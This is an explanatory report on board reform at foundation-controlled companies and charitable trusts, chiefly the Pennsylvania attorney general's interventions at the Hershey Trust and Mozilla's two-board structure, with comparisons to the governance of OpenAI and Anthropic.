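# Board reform at foundation-controlled companies and charitable trusts, and what it teaches AI developers

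## What is a foundation-controlled company, and why compare AI developers with one?

A foundation-controlled company is a business in which a foundation or trust can choose most of the directors. The business is usually an ordinary one that sells a product such as beer, insulin, chocolate or furniture, competes with other firms, and in many cases lists some of its shares on a stock exchange. The foundation or trust has no owners and exists to serve a purpose that its founder set down in writing, such as running a school or paying for medical research.

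Foundation-controlled companies are most common in northern Europe, where examples include Ikea, Heineken and Carlsberg. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations and 70% of the value of its stock market. In Denmark, the controlling body is an industrial foundation (some lawyers prefer "enterprise foundation"), a foundation with its own legal personality that owns or controls a business. Two American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now have controlling bodies that look much like industrial foundations.

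### The gift, the charter and the two boards

Foundation control usually begins with a founder near the end of a working life who does not want to sell a successful company or leave it to the family. The founder instead gives a new legal entity, the foundation, all the shares or enough of them to control the company. *What is Enterprise Foundations?*, a primer from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School, begins its definition with this gift and stresses that it is irrevocable. The founder cannot take the shares back, and the foundation has no members who could claim them. Tax has been one motive, because before 1987 Danish founders could make such a gift free of inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes. Hansmann and Thomsen think founders also want something like immortality, through a company that survives as a monument bearing their name.

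The gift comes with a charter, the founding document that sets the foundation's purpose and rules. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls a Danish paint maker, is typical. It requires the foundation's directors to secure the continuation of the Hempel companies on a sound business footing before they spend profits on culture, science or other good causes. Many charters also forbid the foundation to give up control. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation must keep a controlling interest in the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

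In the United States and Britain, a charitable trust can control a company much as a foundation does. Trustees hold the assets and must use them for a charitable purpose, under the supervision of a state or court. Milton Hershey put his chocolate company into such a trust in 1918 to support a school for orphan boys. The company sold shares to the public in 1927, but the trust kept control. Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Hershey's trustees are free to sell the company. The anthropologist Kurie (2025) points out in *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* that control has lasted because successive generations of trustees chose to keep it.

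The result is two boards, one above the other. The foundation board (the directors or trustees of the controlling body) votes the foundation's shares at the company's shareholder meeting and so elects most or all of the company board. The company board hires the chief executive and oversees the business. At Novo Nordisk, a holding company sits between the foundation and the company and manages the foundation's shares. Some people may sit on both boards. There may be only a few of these overlapping directors or, as at OpenAI, they may be nearly everyone.

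The founder picks the first foundation board. After that, the board is generally self-perpetuating, meaning that its members choose their own successors. Some charters, however, reserve a seat for the founder's descendants, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

### Votes and profits

An ordinary share carries voting rights (the power to elect directors) and economic rights (a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale). A company can separate the two by issuing different classes of share.

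Suppose a company has 100 shares. A foundation holds 30 of them, each with ten votes, and the public holds the other 70, each with one vote. The foundation has 300 of the 370 votes, or 81%, but would receive only 30 million of a 100 million dividend. In general, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares and *k* votes on each has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, if all other shares have one vote. With ten votes a share, a holder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9%, for a majority of the votes. The company in the example could therefore issue up to 229 new one-vote shares to the public, more than tripling its share count, without ending the foundation's majority.

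Novo Nordisk is a real company with nearly the same numbers. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* gives the votes per share as ten for A shares and one for B shares. The holding company owns all the A shares and some B shares, which gives it 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. These figures imply that A shares make up about 24 of the 28 percentage points. The Hershey trust has about 28% of the equity and roughly 80% of the votes.

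The gap between the two percentages matters because the foundation makes the decision but does not bear most of the cost. If the foundation in the example chose a course that cost the company 100 million, outside shareholders would lose 70 million and could not outvote the decision. They may tolerate this if the foundation wants dividends as much as they do, but they have more reason to worry if its purpose is to hold the business back. The clothing company Patagonia avoids the problem by having no outside shareholders. A trust holds the votes, and a separate nonprofit receives the profits.

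### Whom the directors answer to

Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and unhappy shareholders can vote them out, sue them, or sell to a bidder who will replace them. Directors of a foundation-controlled company owe the same duties, and they owe them to all the shareholders, including the minority who bought their shares on the market.

Some companies take on a wider duty by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware law also requires the directors to consider the people affected by the company's conduct. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that the statute offers no guidance on how to balance these interests, and that a court will uphold a decision by informed and disinterested directors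 unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The members of the public who are supposed to benefit cannot sue to enforce these duties.

The foundation board, one level up, owes its duties to a purpose. Because a purpose cannot enforce those duties, the law has to give that job to someone else. The table draws on Fried and Reiter, on Hansmann and Thomsen, and on *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

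| Body | What its directors or trustees must serve | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, through votes and lawsuits |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | A balance of shareholders, people the company affects, and the stated benefit | Shareholders; if the company is unlisted, only holders of at least 2% |
| US nonprofit corporation | Its charitable purpose | Typically its own directors and the state attorney general |
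| Charitable trust, such as Hershey's | Its charitable purpose and beneficiaries | Chiefly the state attorney general, through the courts |
| Danish industrial foundation | The purposes in its charter | A state supervisor, on questions of legality |
| Purpose trust, such as Anthropic's | A stated purpose, with no named beneficiaries | Whoever the trust's founding document or a court appoints |

A foundation can replace a failing company board at the next shareholder meeting. The foundation itself has no shareholders, so no one can vote its directors out or buy it. Danish foundation directors also receive fixed pay that does not depend on the company's profits. Fried and Reiter call people in this position at the AI companies "agents without principals".

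Companies under such boards do not do badly on average, although standard economic theory predicts that they will. Hansmann and Thomsen report that Danish foundation-controlled companies earn about the same return on equity as family firms or companies with dispersed shareholders, and that their earnings are steadier. The comparison is imperfect because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies that are for sale, which removes them from the comparison group. Small foundation-controlled companies also tend to lag. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, attribute the good results to a sense of purpose inside the organization. Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, instead argue that most European foundations want money for their causes and so run their companies much as any profit-seeking owner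 would. Good average results do little to help a foundation whose own board is failing.

### Who can correct a failing foundation board

The board's own members are the first people who could correct its mistakes. They can argue, resign, outvote a colleague or decline to reappoint one. This is the quickest remedy, but a board that appoints its own members tends to choose people who share its views.

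A living founder may have great influence, sometimes as a board member. German law even allows the founder to be a foundation's only director, whereas in Denmark at least a third of the board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family. Once the founder dies, the charter is the only remaining guide to the founder's wishes. Outsiders have little legal standing. Eldar and Ørberg write that Danish donors can sue a nonprofit that fails to pursue its mission, but according to Hansmann and Thomsen, private parties generally cannot sue foundation directors for mismanagement.

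That leaves oversight to the state. Denmark has a supervisor for industrial foundations, which can replace directors in extreme cases but cannot overrule a business decision just because it is bad. It has sometimes intervened over how foundations use their money. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation that built up large surpluses for years, citing fierce competition, until the supervisor ordered it to start paying out for its stated purposes. In an American state the equivalent official is the attorney general, who enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf and can ask a court to step in. Pennsylvania's attorney general did so in 2002, when Hershey's trustees wanted to sell the company, and a court halted the sale.

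Staff and the press have no legal power over a foundation board, but they are often the first to influence it. In Kurie's account of Hershey, the state acted only after sustained pressure from workers, residents, school alumni, journalists and former trustees. An attorney general has many charities to watch and may not look closely at one until somebody complains loudly. Employees can also exert pressure by leaving, though nothing guarantees that they will do so in support of the charter.

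### Why OpenAI and Anthropic invite the comparison

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose mission was to see that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power and staff it wanted, so in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. That board's successor at the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors, now on terms that two state attorneys general set in 2025. At Anthropic, a rival developer, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. At both companies, people whom investors did not choose have power over a business that investors paid for, and they have a written purpose to uphold. Kurie calls Hershey a clear precedent for OpenAI. Fried and Reiter reject the parallel, arguing that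 Hershey's trustees need the company's profits, whereas OpenAI's mission may require giving up profits.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's foundation board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to OpenAI (2023). Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the cause was a pattern rather than any single event. Fortune (2026) reported that the pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Three days after the dismissal, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman, also signed, and has since testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again,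 and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, joined the new board.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay or stop Microsoft from offering them jobs. Observers disagree about what went wrong. Fried and Reiter see a board that nobody could hold to account and that nearly wiped out the company and its investors. Eldar and Ørberg see an outside investor with enough leverage to make the nonprofit's voting control almost meaningless. These readings are compatible, and a reform that dealt with only one problem would leave the other in place.

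Older foundation-controlled companies have had more time than AI developers to make mistakes and correct them. Few of them are American, because since 1969 federal tax law has penalized private foundations that hold more than 20% of a business. Hershey's trust escaped that rule, and OpenAI's nonprofit avoided it by getting donations from enough sources to count as a public charity.

Four companies are useful precedents. Hershey, the American chocolate maker, has a controlling trust whose trustees have faced repeated lawsuits and state intervention since the failed sale of 2002. The Mozilla Foundation, a US nonprofit, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Each has its own board, and the corporation has no outside shareholders. The Guardian, a British newspaper, belongs to the Scott Trust. The online publication The Elysian lists it with Novo Nordisk and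 Bosch among companies with nonprofit-controlled boards. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, has public shareholders on two continents and a controlling foundation that replaced much of the company board in 2025.

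## How did Pennsylvania force the Hershey Trust to reform its board, and did the reforms work?

Pennsylvania's attorney general has pushed the Hershey trust into changing its board three times, in 2002, 2013 and 2016. The office used its right to take a charity to court, and each time the trustees agreed to changes before a full trial. The 2002 and 2013 changes did not last. The 2016 changes were stricter and have brought new people onto the board, though a former chairman has since sued his colleagues for financial records.

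### One group of trustees, several boards

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded their school in 1909 through a deed of trust. The Hershey Trust Company holds the assets as trustee, and a board of managers runs the school and directs how the trust invests and spends. The managers must come from the trust company's board, as Justice Eakin of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court noted in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006). In practice the two boards have had the same members, whom almost everyone calls the trustees. They are the foundation board, and they choose their own successors.

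The trustees vote the trust's shares in the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and have often put fellow trustees on its board. They also control Hershey Entertainment & Resorts, a local leisure business. Each board paid its members separately. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general, reportedly received about $500,000 a year from three linked boards (Nonprofit Issues, *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*).

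The trust is so rich for the size of its school that trustees can spend badly for years before any child there notices. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) put its assets in 2005 at $8.8 billion, for a school of about 1,700 children. By 2016 it had $12 billion and about 2,000 pupils, or $6 million for each child. Its assets reached $24 billion in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *What Is the Hershey Trust and Why Can It Block Takeover Deals* (2024).

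The trust's original deed admitted only "poor, healthy, white, male orphans", and the trustees went to the county court to remove the restrictions. The court approved the current text, Milton Hershey School's *Second Restated Deed of Trust* (1976), which allows girls and children who are not orphans to attend. So the state was involved in the trust's affairs long before anyone tried to sell the company.

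### The attempted sale of 2002

The trustees wanted to sell because more than half of the trust's money was in one company. Spreading money over many companies can lower the risk without lowering the expected return. For example, if ten companies have independent returns with the same average and the same variance *σ*², a portfolio split equally among them has the same average return as any one of them, but its variance is 10 × (1/10)² × *σ*², or *σ*²/10. The collapse of Enron and of technology shares had made the trustees nervous about having so much in one company, and in December 2001 the attorney general's own staff reportedly urged them to diversify.

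On July 25, 2002, The Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling stake in Hershey. They had rejected milder options, such as having the company buy back part of the stake at a premium. Hershey's chief executive broke the news to employees "with tears in his eyes". Six former trustees publicly opposed the sale, and residents held a "Derail the Sale" rally and put up yard signs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor that November, and both he and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, opposed the sale.

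Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the county court with jurisdiction over the trust, to make any sale subject to its approval, and then to forbid a sale until it had considered the matter. His office conceded that the trust was imprudently concentrated in one stock but argued that nothing required a sale within days or weeks. Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, predicted at the hearing that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the old one in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser called the portfolio twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the trust's school.

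The judge issued a preliminary injunction the next day, September 4. Many lawyers expected a higher court to overturn it. On September 17 the trustees met to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, had offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share. The chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours the trustees voted ten to seven to reject all the bids. On September 18 the appeals court upheld the injunction by four votes to one.

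In October the judge lifted the injunction but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. He also criticized the board as too large and too "distant and disconnected" from the charity. In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including the seven who had voted to go on with the sale and three who had voted against it, and that four new members, all from central Pennsylvania, would join. The state had replaced most of the board in four months, without any court finding that a trustee had broken the law.

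### What the abandoned sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the episode to measure the cost of the trust's control. They ran an event study, which compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. They estimated the expected return as *λ* + *φM*, where *M* is that day's return on the S&P 500, and *λ* and *φ* come from a regression on the 100 trading days before the news broke. They attributed the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the expected return, to the news.

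Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on July 25. The model predicted a slight fall, so the abnormal return was 25.5%. Some rival food and chocolate companies also had unusual gains that day, but when Klick and Sitkoff allowed for them, Hershey's abnormal return was still 22.6%. On September 18, the first trading day after the vote, the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00, an abnormal loss of nearly 12%.

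Event studies of a single company are fragile because its shares can jump for many reasons, so Klick and Sitkoff repeated the calculation on 600 days picked at random from the three years on either side of the sale attempt to see how often Hershey's shares moved sharply in ordinary times. Compared with those days, the jump on the announcement and the fall after the vote remained highly significant. The fall of about 4% on the day of the injunction was significant only at the 9% level, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

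Klick and Sitkoff then put the loss at $2.7 billion for all shareholders and $850 million for the trust. Both figures are too high because the calculation applies the 25.5% rise to the company's market value after the jump, $10.7 billion, instead of its value the day before, about $8.5 billion. The correct total is about $2.2 billion, and the trust's 32% share of it is about $700 million. Their conclusion still holds, since Wrigley's offer was $26.50 a share above the price before the news, a premium that would have been worth about $1.2 billion to the trust.

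It is less clear that the jump measures bad stewardship. Klick and Sitkoff reason that the trustees, who held more than three-quarters of the votes, could have imposed better management themselves, and that news of a sale would then have moved the price much less. But bidders usually pay a premium for control, partly because they expect savings from combining two businesses, which the trustees could not have achieved on their own. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trustees gave up the money whatever its source. That is a good argument that the trust lost money by keeping the company, but a weaker one that the trustees had been running it badly.

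Keeping the shares did not turn out badly over the next 14 years either. Reuters reported in *The Hershey Trust Will Discuss a Major Board Overhaul This Week* (2016) that by August 2016 they had returned 384% with dividends, against 133% for the S&P 500, but gave no starting date for the comparison. A good result does not show that the risk was sensible, and Sitkoff still criticized the trust in that article for its "breathtaking concentration in the stock of a single company".

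### Does the town have a claim on the trust?

Fisher's case depended on the argument that the public at large is the "ultimate beneficiary" of every charitable trust, and that trustees therefore may not run a trust in a way that injures the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its purpose. This trust's purpose was a school, and its deed did not mention jobs or the town's prosperity. *Milton Hershey's Trust*, an article from the donors' association Philanthropy Roundtable, sides with the trustees on the law and adds that Milton Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once.

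Local people made an argument that did not depend on the deed. J. Bruce McKinney, an alumnus who had been a trustee for 14 years, told Zehr (2002), in *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant*, that Milton Hershey had meant the school, the company and the community to be "all woven together". August Memmi, a supervisor of the township that includes Hershey, responded to Klick and Sitkoff's study in the magazine Florida Trend. He said that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that the town would lose its identity if the company went. An event study cannot measure how much this matters to residents, because share prices do not include what they would pay to keep their town as it is. Klick and Sitkoff did calculate that keeping it that way cost the trust $67,000 per resident, or about $55,000 on the corrected figures.

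It is doubtful that the injunction saved many jobs. Fisher claimed in television advertisements that he had saved over 6,000. But Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, and in 2007 Hershey, still controlled by the trust, announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

The judge had a better reason for stopping the sale, which was that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs. He therefore thought a sale "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs". Several hundred million dollars more would have done little for a school that was not spending what it had. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the same surplus is a reason to widen the trust's purpose. Courts can do this under the doctrine of *cy pres*, which in some states now covers a charity with more assets than its purpose requires. The 2002 dispute did not lead anyone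 to try it.

Pennsylvania's legislature sided with the town. A law that the governor signed on November 6, 2002 requires trustees of a charity to consider an investment's economic importance to its community. Before selling control of a listed company that came from the founder, they must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees. If the attorney general objects in court, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, for example because it will keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust, or because the charity's purpose will suffer without it. Klick and Sitkoff call this a radical departure from ordinary trust law. The law made it much harder for the trustees to give up control but did not change how they chose one another or what they were paid.

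### The settlements of 2002 and 2013

A separate dispute over the trustees' conduct was already under way when the sale became public. After a scathing accreditation review in 1989, the school began to shift from farm and trade training towards college preparation. The alumni association objected and accused the trustees of conflicts of interest. In 2000, a law firm acting as special counsel found the accusations groundless, but the association called the firm's report biased. The alumni then took their complaints to Fisher, who investigated.

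The resulting agreement, which Fisher announced in the summer of 2002 along with his opposition to the sale, barred trustees from the board of any other entity that the Hershey Trust Company owned or controlled, including the chocolate company. Under it, the school would also admit more children from very poor families. The school's spokesman stressed that Fisher had found no breach of the deed. But the ban on linked boards did not last. By 2013 trustees were again serving on them, and the dispute had moved on to how many seats each trustee could hold.

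The alumni could not enforce the agreement or anything else about the trust, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2006 that their association had no standing to sue the trustees. That left the attorney general as the only outsider with the power to act. In 2010 the attorney general's office began reviewing how the trust was run, prompted by the trust's 2006 purchase of a golf course next to the school. In 2011 Robert Reese, a board member, accused his colleagues of financial irregularities. He alleged, among other things, that several trustees had held an interest in the golf course and that the trust had paid several times its appraised value. Reese withdrew his charges when he lost his seat on the board. The attorney general's office continued its review without him and held no public hearings.

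Kathleen Kane, who became attorney general in January 2013, settled the matter that May. She found the price of the golf course reasonable given the school's long-term plans for the land, dismissed the conflict-of-interest charges and imposed no penalties. The Hershey Trust Company (2013) announced that the state had found no evidence "sufficient to establish the breach of fiduciary duties", and its chairman, Robert Cavanaugh, said that there had been no wrongdoing. The trustees accepted these new rules:

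- They would receive $30,000 a year each, with extra for the chairs of the board and its committees, plus $4,500 for each board meeting of more than four hours that they attended in person. Any increase would need a pay study.
- No more than three could sit on the chocolate company's board and no more than one on the resort company's, and nobody could sit on both.
- They had to adopt limits on travel expenses, and they and their families could not accept favors worth over $100 from the trust's suppliers.
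- They would give the state 30 days' notice of large property deals and file an annual report.
- They would use their "best efforts" to recruit people who knew about children at risk, schools, investment and property.

Some observers called the settlement a "whitewash", while the alumni association thought it was a positive step. Three years later, the state was investigating whether the trustees had complied with its terms.

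### Why the 2013 terms failed

The 2013 settlement changed the rules but left the same people in charge of applying them. All five trustees whom the state later forced out were already on the board when it took effect, including Cavanaugh, the chairman who had praised it. According to Reuters' *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016), Cavanaugh and Joseph Senser had joined in 2001, Velma Redmond in 2003, and James Nevels and James Mead in 2007. The ten-year limit on service was only a custom, according to Reuters (2016), and the first three had exceeded it.

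The trustees also spent more than $3.6 million of the trust's money on two internal investigations of trustees' conduct, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. One law firm received about $3 million to investigate whether two trustees had traded Hershey shares on inside information. Another received $650,000 to decide whether a former chairman had broken the conflict-of-interest policy when his son obtained an internship with a firm that managed some of the trust's money. The lawyers cleared everyone, perhaps rightly, but the investigations cost as much as a year's pay for more than 30 trustees at the rate the state later set. The state took no part in either investigation and learned much of what it knew from newspaper reports.

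The pay terms were loose as well. A trustee who attended 18 long meetings a year would have earned $111,000, and the formula did not limit the number of meetings. The trust only had to try to recruit experts in childhood education. By 2016 the press was reporting what DuVall (2016), in *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*, described as lavish pay and exorbitant travel claims.

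### The terms of 2016

The attorney general's office asked Redmond, Senser and Cavanaugh to step down, and it could have asked the Orphans' Court to remove them if they refused. Richard Zilmer, who had been vice chairman in 2013, resigned in July without giving a reason. Later that month the trustees and the state reached a deal in principle that spared both sides a court fight, according to Reuters' *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016). The terms below come from the attorney general's announcement, published by FOX43, and from Nonprofit Issues. The last column matches each term to the problem it seems to address, though the state did not make every match itself.

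| Term in the 2016 settlement | Rule before it | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' service at most, with one extra year in exceptional cases; one-year terms; no re-election from the year a member turns 75 | Ten years, by custom | Three trustees had served 13 to 15 years |
| Cavanaugh, Senser and Nevels leave by the end of 2016; Mead and Redmond by the end of 2017 | Nobody had to leave in 2013 | The people who had broken with custom still ran the board |
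| $110,000 a year for trust company directors, plus up to $30,000 for the chair and $10,000 for a committee chair; rises no larger than Social Security's | $30,000 plus fees for each long meeting | Pay without a ceiling |
| $80,000 at most from the trust company for anyone also on the chocolate or resort company's board | No such reduction | Trustees collecting several fees |
| At most three trustees on the chocolate company's board; nobody on all three related boards; notice to the state before a trustee takes a paid seat at the resort company | Similar limits from 2013 | Concentration of paid seats, as in LeRoy Zimmerman's case |
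| 30 days' notice to the attorney general of each nominee, with a résumé and any ties to sitting members | No notice | A closed circle choosing its own successors |
| Yearly evaluation of each member | No stated requirement | Re-election by habit |
| Best efforts to enlarge the board from ten to 13 | Ten members | Too few people, with too little knowledge of schools or investment |
| Asking trust staff to help a relative get a job with one of the trust's suppliers counts as a conflict of interest | A general ban on favors | The internship |

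The attorney general gets notice of nominees in time to object but cannot veto them. To block a nominee, the attorney general would have to persuade the trustees or go to court. The pay ceiling covers only what the trust company pays. A trustee who also sits on the chocolate company's board gives up $30,000 from the trust company but keeps the chocolate company's entire fee, so the second seat is less lucrative but still attractive.

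The state did not recover the $3.6 million. Newspapers had reported that it wanted the trustees to repay the money, but the final agreement called repayment "unwarranted". As in 2013, no trustee paid a penalty.

### The attorneys general had interests of their own

The people enforcing these rules were politicians, and some of them were close to the board. LeRoy Zimmerman was attorney general before he became one of the best-paid members of the board, which the attorney general's office supervises. The trust paid $15,000 to sponsor a state Republican Party event, which Kane attributed to an "invoicing error" that the trust had corrected. Her 2013 settlement barred trustees and their families from donating to candidates for attorney general or Orphans' Court judge, or to anyone holding either office who was running for a different one. The ban was presumably meant to keep trustees from buying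 goodwill from their own regulators.

Elections could also make an attorney general too eager to intervene. Fisher fought the 2002 sale while running for governor, a race he lost by almost ten points. In 2016 both candidates for attorney general spoke against a sale of Hershey. The Republican, John Rafferty, had "serious reservations". The Democrat, Josh Shapiro, promised to protect the company from "multi-national corporations and Wall Street investors", and he won. Pennsylvania's voters include the company's workers and neighbors, but few voters have a child at the school.

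Kane could not sign off on the 2016 settlement in the ordinary way because her law license was suspended while she awaited trial for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. Her office issued the agreement in its own name. She was later convicted and resigned. Career lawyers in the charities section, led by Mark Pacella, handled the case and probably did more to keep it going than any elected official did.

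### The board since 2016

The 2016 terms had their quickest effect on the board's membership. With five compulsory departures, Zilmer's resignation and three additional seats, the trustees had up to nine places to fill by the end of 2017 on a board of 13. They hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find candidates. Because of the ten-year limit, anyone who was on the board before the settlement should have left by now, apart from a possible one-year extension. In January 2026, according to Hershey Trust Company's *News & Updates*, three new people joined the boards of both the trust company and the school. The state has never required the two boards to have different members, so the same people still decide how to invest the money and how to spend it.

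The settlement's limit on trustees' pay started at $110,000 and rises with Social Security cost-of-living increases. Those increases add up to about 35% since 2016, which would put the limit near $150,000 in 2026. The trustees' pay can therefore rise with prices but, unlike in 2013, no faster.

The board's conduct is harder to judge, and the best evidence is a lawsuit. In April 2021 Robert Heist, a lawyer and board member, sued his own board. He had sought detailed records for over a year, while he was the school board's chairman, according to *Board member sues powerful Hershey School, claims he's being denied financial records* (Fernandez and Keith, 2021). In court papers he alleged that millions of dollars had gone unaccounted for at the school. At a hearing that August, a judge pressed lawyers for both sides on the details of the dispute (Spotlight PA, 2021).

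Heist's allegations are not findings, and boards sometimes have good reasons to restrict what one member can see. Even so, it is remarkable that a chairman could not get the records he wanted by asking for them. The 2016 terms regulate who sits on the board, how long they serve and how much they are paid. They also require regular reports to the attorney general on admissions, school programs and student safety. None of the announced terms gives an individual trustee a right to see the accounts.

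One of the new rules may even make dissent riskier. Trustees now serve one-year terms, and their colleagues decide whether to re-elect them, so a majority can drop a critic as easily as a poor performer and needs to wait at most a year to do it. Reese's case, in which the accuser lost his seat and then withdrew his accusations, came before this rule.

### Mondelez's offers in 2016 and 2024

Mondelez bid $23 billion for Hershey in June 2016, while the state was still investigating the trustees. Hershey's board unanimously rejected the bid (Kell, 2016, *Hershey Rejects Mondelez's $23 Billion Takeover Bid*). Sources told Reuters that the directors thought the price was too low for the trust to consider seriously. Half of the offer was in cash, so it would have let the trust diversify, much as Wrigley's offer would have. About two-thirds of the trust's investments were then in Hershey shares,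 a higher proportion than in 2002.

Mondelez tried again in late 2024, when Hershey's shares had fallen by about a third from their 2023 peak. Bloomberg's *Hershey's Main Owner Rejects Mondelez's Offer as Too Low* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that this time the trust itself turned down the preliminary offer as too low. If the trust still had two-thirds of its money in Hershey, the fall in the shares had cut its value by more than a fifth.

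The trustees may be unwilling to sell even at a higher price, although both refusals make it look as if they would sell for enough money. Since 2002 they have known that an attorney general could take them to court over a sale and make them prove that it was necessary. "Too low" is therefore a convenient answer for trustees who think the state would block a sale at any price. Some observers in 2016 expected the new trustees with financial experience to be more willing to sell, but those trustees gave the same answer as their predecessors.

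The trust could lower its risk without selling the company. The shares in its 28% stake carry roughly ten votes each. If the shares it sold became ordinary one-vote shares, it could sell half its holding and keep about 62% of the votes. The company has occasionally bought back some of the trust's shares. In March 2026 the Hershey Trust Company adopted a 10b5-1 plan, which lets a shareholder who may hold inside information trade on instructions fixed in advance. Such a plan would suit a gradual sale. If the trust kept a majority of the votes, the sale would not need the proof that the 2002 law requires for giving up control.

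## What do Mozilla's leadership crises show about one mission with two boards?

Mozilla has replaced its leaders and rearranged its boards several times since 2014 without a court or attorney general forcing it to. Staff, users and the press drove out one chief executive within two weeks. Later, as people abandoned the Firefox browser and critics complained about executive pay, the boards recruited new directors. They also ended an arrangement in which Mitchell Baker chaired both the foundation board and the company board and, for almost four years, ran the company too. Those changes addressed a real weakness. In 2026, however, Mozilla put a third board between the other two, and the people who appoint most of its members are nearly the same people who sit on it.

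### Why a charity set up a taxable company

The Mozilla project has built open-source software since 1998, and the Mozilla Foundation has overseen the project since 2003. By the summer of 2005, Firefox had nearly 10% of the browser market, and other companies wanted to do business with its makers. In August, Mozilla Foundation (2005) announced that it had formed a wholly owned subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, and that many of the Foundation's developers and marketing staff would move there. The Foundation stayed in charge of the source code and the project's rules.

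Baker (2005), who became the Corporation's first president, explained on her blog why the Foundation created it. Lawyers knew what nonprofit law allowed a museum or a university to do, but a charity that gave software to consumers was new, so the Foundation could not easily tell which commercial deals it could sign or which kinds of revenue were proper. A taxable company has more freedom, so the Foundation set one up and told it to earn money only where that served the Foundation's goals. Baker stressed that the Corporation was not an investment vehicle and would not be a candidate for a stock market listing.

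The Foundation owned every share, so its control was simple on paper. The company was incorporated as M.F. Technologies, and under the Mozilla Foundation's *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies* its primary purpose was to advance the Foundation's objectives. The Foundation elected the company's directors every year and could remove any or all of them without cause. As the only shareholder, it could do both by written consent, without a meeting. The company board chose the officers and could dismiss them at any time.

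Nobody has similar power over the Foundation. Its bylaws give all corporate powers to its board, which chooses its own successors because the Foundation has no members to elect them. In *Mozilla Foundation has no members*, a blogger at hacktivis.me quotes part of the bylaws and complains that regular contributors to the software have no say in the Foundation's decisions.

The two boards overlapped from the start. The Foundation had five directors and the Corporation three, and Baker was on both boards. Brendan Eich, another founder of the project, sat on the Foundation's board and became the Corporation's chief technical officer. Two of the Foundation's five directors therefore worked for the company they were supposed to supervise. This probably helped a small organization whose leaders already knew one another, but it left few people in a position to disagree with them.

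### Where the money comes from

In 2006, its first full year, the Corporation took in $66.8 million and spent $19.8 million. According to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*, 85% of the revenue came from Google, which paid mainly to be Firefox's default search engine.

The sums have grown tenfold, but Mozilla's dependence on search deals has hardly changed. Firefox brought in $658.5 million in 2024, according to Mozilla's annual report for 2025. Heise's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI* puts the historical share of revenue from search deals, mostly with Google, at 80 to 90%. If that held in 2024, search brought in between about $530 million and $590 million. The Mozilla Foundation's audited statements show that royalties, which include search payments, fell from $527.6 million in 2021 to $510.4 million in 2022. Firefox's 2024 revenue may include more than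 royalties, so it does not prove that search income has recovered.

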